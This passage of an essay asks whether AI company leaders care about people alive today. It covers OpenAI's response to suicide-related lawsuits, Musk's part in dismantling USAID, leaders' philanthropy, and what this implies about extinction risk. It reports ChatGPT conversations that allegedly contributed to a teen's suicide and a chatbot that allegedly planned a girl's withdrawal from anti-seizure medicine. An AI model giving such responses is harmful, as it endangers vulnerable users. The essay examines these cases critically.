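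OpenAI's leaders have known the scale of the problem since the autumn of 2025 at the latest. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Dataconomy (2025) points out that this is over a million people a week, since ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users. The estimate is rough, because detecting rare cases also produces false alarms, and the estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. In September 2025 Altman had guessed that about 1,500 people a week had probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT and still died by suicide. That is roughly a tenth of the world's weekly suicides, so he may have just assumed that a tenth of the world used ChatGPT.

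OpenAI moved quickly once the Raines sued, admitting the same day that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". A week later it announced a 120-day plan that included sending some distressed users' conversations to a more careful model, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). It changed ChatGPT's default model on 3 October, 38 days after the suit, and estimates that its changes cut faulty responses about self-harm by 65%. On a deliberately difficult test, the new model still fell short of OpenAI's standards 9% of the time, down from 23%.

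A company facing a lawsuit like this would act quickly whatever its leaders felt. If OpenAI could move this fast, it's also unclear why it hadn't acted sooner, since it wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time". It may have delayed partly because safeguards can make the product worse. On 14 October Altman wrote that the new restrictions had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users" and that he would soon relax them. But some precautions seem to have almost no downside. OpenAI later added "safety summaries" to help the model notice risk that builds up over many messages, and found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with them and answers without. Either nobody had thought of the summaries earlier or they hadn't been a priority.

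Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count 13 new complaints against the company in two days of October 2026, eight of them from state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of falsely claiming that its products were safe, and they treat its unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research as part of the deception. One of the new private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026), the group that brought it. Claims now go beyond suicide, and Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes a couple who allege that the chatbot designed their daughter's schedule for coming off her anti-seizure medicine. A California court is handling many of the earlier cases together.

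If the allegations are true, OpenAI cared about its users' safety, but less than about meeting a launch date. That is a serious charge, but it isn't indifference, because an indifferent company would have had no reason to tell its model to offer crisis resources, except perhaps to avoid bad publicity.

### Musk and the end of USAID

The US Agency for International Development (USAID) was the world's largest funder of humanitarian and development aid. President Trump froze its funding on 20 January 2025. Musk was then leading the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which looked for government spending to cut. On 2 February he called USAID a "criminal organization" and wrote "Time for it to die". The next day he boasted that he had spent the weekend "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". *Elon Musk's zero accountability life* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) sets out this timeline. On 10 March Marco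 Rubio, the secretary of state, announced the end of 83% of the agency's programmes and thanked DOGE.

Musk's part in these decisions is disputed. That March a federal judge wrote that the evidence so far suggested Musk had decided to shut USAID's headquarters and website, and had not just advised (quoted in Michigan Public, 2025). An appeals court suspended the judge's order ten days later. In February 2026 the same judge ordered Musk to testify (Bravender, 2026, *Judge orders Musk deposition over DOGE’s agency takedown*), and the government appealed. Trump and Rubio had the formal power, so at most Musk shares the responsibility with them.

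The best-known and highest estimate of the consequences comes from Cavalcanti, de Sales and colleagues (2025). In *Evaluating the impact of two decades of USAID interventions*, they compared death rates in 133 countries from 2001 to 2021 with USAID spending per person, adjusting for income, education, sanitation and other factors. They concluded that the spending had prevented about 92 million deaths. They then simulated an 83% cut in 2025 followed by a possible end to all funding, and predicted 14 million extra deaths by 2030 (range 8.5 to 19.7 million).

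Reason's *Did Elon Musk Sentence Millions to Death by Dismantling USAID?* (2026) calls this statistical nonsense. If the world's death rate had stayed at its 2001 level, about 79 million more people would have died over the period, which is fewer than USAID is said to have saved. Yank-Jacobs replied that the world's population was ageing, which pushes death rates up. Allowing for that raises the total to 160 million, but USAID would still account for 58% of it. Reason adds that the same research group later linked aid from all donors to a 23% fall in mortality and USAID alone to a 15% fall, although USAID provided only about a sixth of the money.

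Reason goes too far in claiming that the same method would have credited the stock market or selfies, because the researchers compared countries that received different amounts of aid. But the method could easily credit USAID with the effects of other improvements that happened while it was spending more, such as cheaper HIV drugs, and the 92 million figure is very hard to believe.

Simpler estimates are lower and more credible. The Center for Global Development (2025) divided the money cut by the cost of saving a life, $3,457 for health aid and $17,837 for humanitarian aid, and estimated that between 500,000 and a million lives were lost in 2025. Brooke Nichols of Boston University, who models individual programmes, projects 781,343 deaths over one year. Both methods can miss the effect of governments and charities that step in, and Nichols has said that "the error bars are huge" (Michigan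 Public (2025)). The Center for Global Development concedes that any estimate is guesswork without better data from the ground, but has little doubt that many people have died.

Musk denies that the cuts to foreign aid killed anyone. In early 2025 he wrote, as quoted by Truthout, "No one has died as a result of a brief pause" to check foreign aid. That May he asked Bill Gates for "any evidence whatsoever" that the cuts had killed children, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2026 he claimed that critics couldn't name one person who had died.

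NPR's *Trump's team says 'no children' died from USAID cuts* (2026) named three children who died after the cuts. Abdullahi Ibrahim, a ten-year-old in Nigeria, died of an asthma attack after his clinic began charging for medicine that USAID had paid for. Ibrahim Garba, who was eight, died of typhoid when his family couldn't afford a second course of antibiotics. Purity Wamboi, 16, died in Kenya of tuberculosis that doctors had first taken for pneumonia, after USAID money for most of the local health visitors ran out. Garba hadn't finished his first course and an earlier visit might not have saved Wamboi, so nobody can be certain that the cuts killed either of them. Still, anyone looking honestly for evidence that the cuts had killed children would have found some. *How Many People Did DOGE Really Kill?*, in the conservative Daily Wire, argues that counting the dead in millions is unfair but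 calls denials like the Trump team's "damnable".

Musk could easily have learned of the danger. Nicholas Enrich, a senior USAID health official, wrote memos predicting between 71,000 and 166,000 extra malaria deaths a year, and the administration put him on leave. Nobody has shown that Musk read the memos, but newspapers soon reported their warnings.

DOGE could have remedied this cheaply by reviewing the programmes while they kept running. USAID spent about $9.5 billion on health in 2023, so a 90-day review would have delayed at most about $2.3 billion in savings. Rubio exempted life-saving aid on 28 January, but payment delays and cancelled contracts still left clinics short of medicine.

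Musk told the cabinet that DOGE had "accidentally canceled" Ebola prevention and immediately restored it. Current and former officials said DOGE had not immediately restored it, according to the Daily Herald's *Musk claims DOGE ‘restored’ Ebola prevention effort. Officials disagree*.

Musk may sincerely have believed that the agency was corrupt and that the useful parts had survived. If so, he was mistaken, but he had a duty to check and seems to have made little effort to, even after more than a year of warnings. Some defenders would add that a government may put its own citizens first, and the economist Tim Harford accepts in *The many tragedies of ending US aid* (2025) that refusing to save someone is different from murder. Neither point explains the hurry, and the jokes, the cheap alternative and the long denial are together fairly good evidence that Musk gave these particular people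 very little weight.

Musk's actions in government are almost no evidence about Altman, Amodei or Hassabis, who had no part in them. They are more relevant to Musk's own AI company, where he has far more control than he had in government. Gates, who made his fortune in the same industry, promised in May 2025 to give away nearly all of it, about $200 billion, by 2045, much of it for health in poor countries.

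### Cures, gifts and safer cars

Some of the same leaders have also put money and work into keeping people alive. Hassabis's team at Google DeepMind built AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. In 2022 the company put more than 200 million predictions online for anyone to use, and Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2024. No one can say how many lives AlphaFold has saved, because knowing a protein's shape is only an early step towards a drug.

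Driverless cars have more measurable results. From 2009, Larry Page backed Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, according to the company's own researchers. Waymo sells the rides, so it has a commercial interest in that finding. Still, Page's support for the project seems at odds with critics' portrayal of him as content to see humanity replaced.

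Others have given money. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan promised $3 billion over ten years towards curing, preventing or managing all disease by the end of the century. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, funds both AI safety research and global health with his wife, Cari Tuna. Their foundation allocated $300 million in 2021 alone to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell. GiveWell estimates that its best charities save a life for roughly $5,000, and at that rate $300 million would save about 60,000 people.

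Altman helped pay for a trial that gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. They spent more on food, rent and helping relatives, but early improvements in their mental health faded. He also invested $180 million in Retro Biosciences, which hopes to extend healthy life by ten years, though the investment could make him richer.

Much larger sums have only been promised. OpenAI's foundation committed $25 billion in October 2025 to health and to protecting society from AI's risks, and Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Musk's record is a reason to wait and see what happens to such money. He donated about $5.7 billion in Tesla shares to charity in 2021, but the *New York Times* found that his foundation gave away $421 million less in 2023 than the tax rules required.

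Critics reply that generosity improves a donor's reputation, and it often does. Andrew Carnegie paid for more than 2,500 libraries, and in 1892 his steel company broke a strike at Homestead, Pennsylvania, in a fight that killed about ten people. But a donor who wanted only a good reputation would favour causes that impress the people he needs to impress. Mosquito nets for strangers in Malawi are a poor choice for that, so Moskovitz's giving is better evidence of concern than a cancer institute with the donor's name on it. The size of a gift relative to the donor's wealth also matters. Zuckerberg was worth around $50 billion when he made his promise, so giving $300 million a year was like someone with $100,000 giving $600 a year, which is generous by most people's standards but an amount he would hardly have noticed.

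### Why one kind of neglect doesn't prove the other

Musk has warned about human extinction for more than a decade, but he made jokes while closing an agency that kept people alive. Zuckerberg has funded medical research on a large scale, but he has called fear of an AI takeover hysterical. A critic who judged either man's attitude to people living now from his record on extinction risk, or the reverse, would be mistaken.

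People can give little weight to present harm and still care about extinction, as a strict utilitarian might. Someone else may care about his own children and his civilisation but not about strangers in Nigeria, and extinction would destroy all of them. People can just as easily care about present harm and do nothing about extinction. A doctor who has spent her life treating malaria may ignore hostile superintelligence because she thinks it is science fiction. She would be horrified if she thought extinction was likely, so she isn't indifferent to it.

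Concern for people living now overlaps with concern for humanity's survival, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them too. A leader who doesn't care about them has one less reason to prevent it. Neglect of present harm is therefore some evidence of how a leader would weigh a risk to everybody, but it is weak evidence, because the leader's other reasons to prevent a catastrophe, including his own survival, may be strong enough.

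The two cases may be better evidence of how these men handle mistakes than of what they feel. Musk told the cabinet that when DOGE made mistakes it would "fix it very quickly". On the day Raine died, Altman told a TED audience that OpenAI learns to make AI safe by releasing it and "getting feedback while the stakes are relatively low". This is a reasonable way to improve most products, but it works only if someone notices the harm and can repair it. Raine's parents learned what ChatGPT had told their son only when they searched his devices after his death. A leader who cares a great deal about humanity could still be dangerous if he relied on the same method for a system that could kill everyone the first time it failed.
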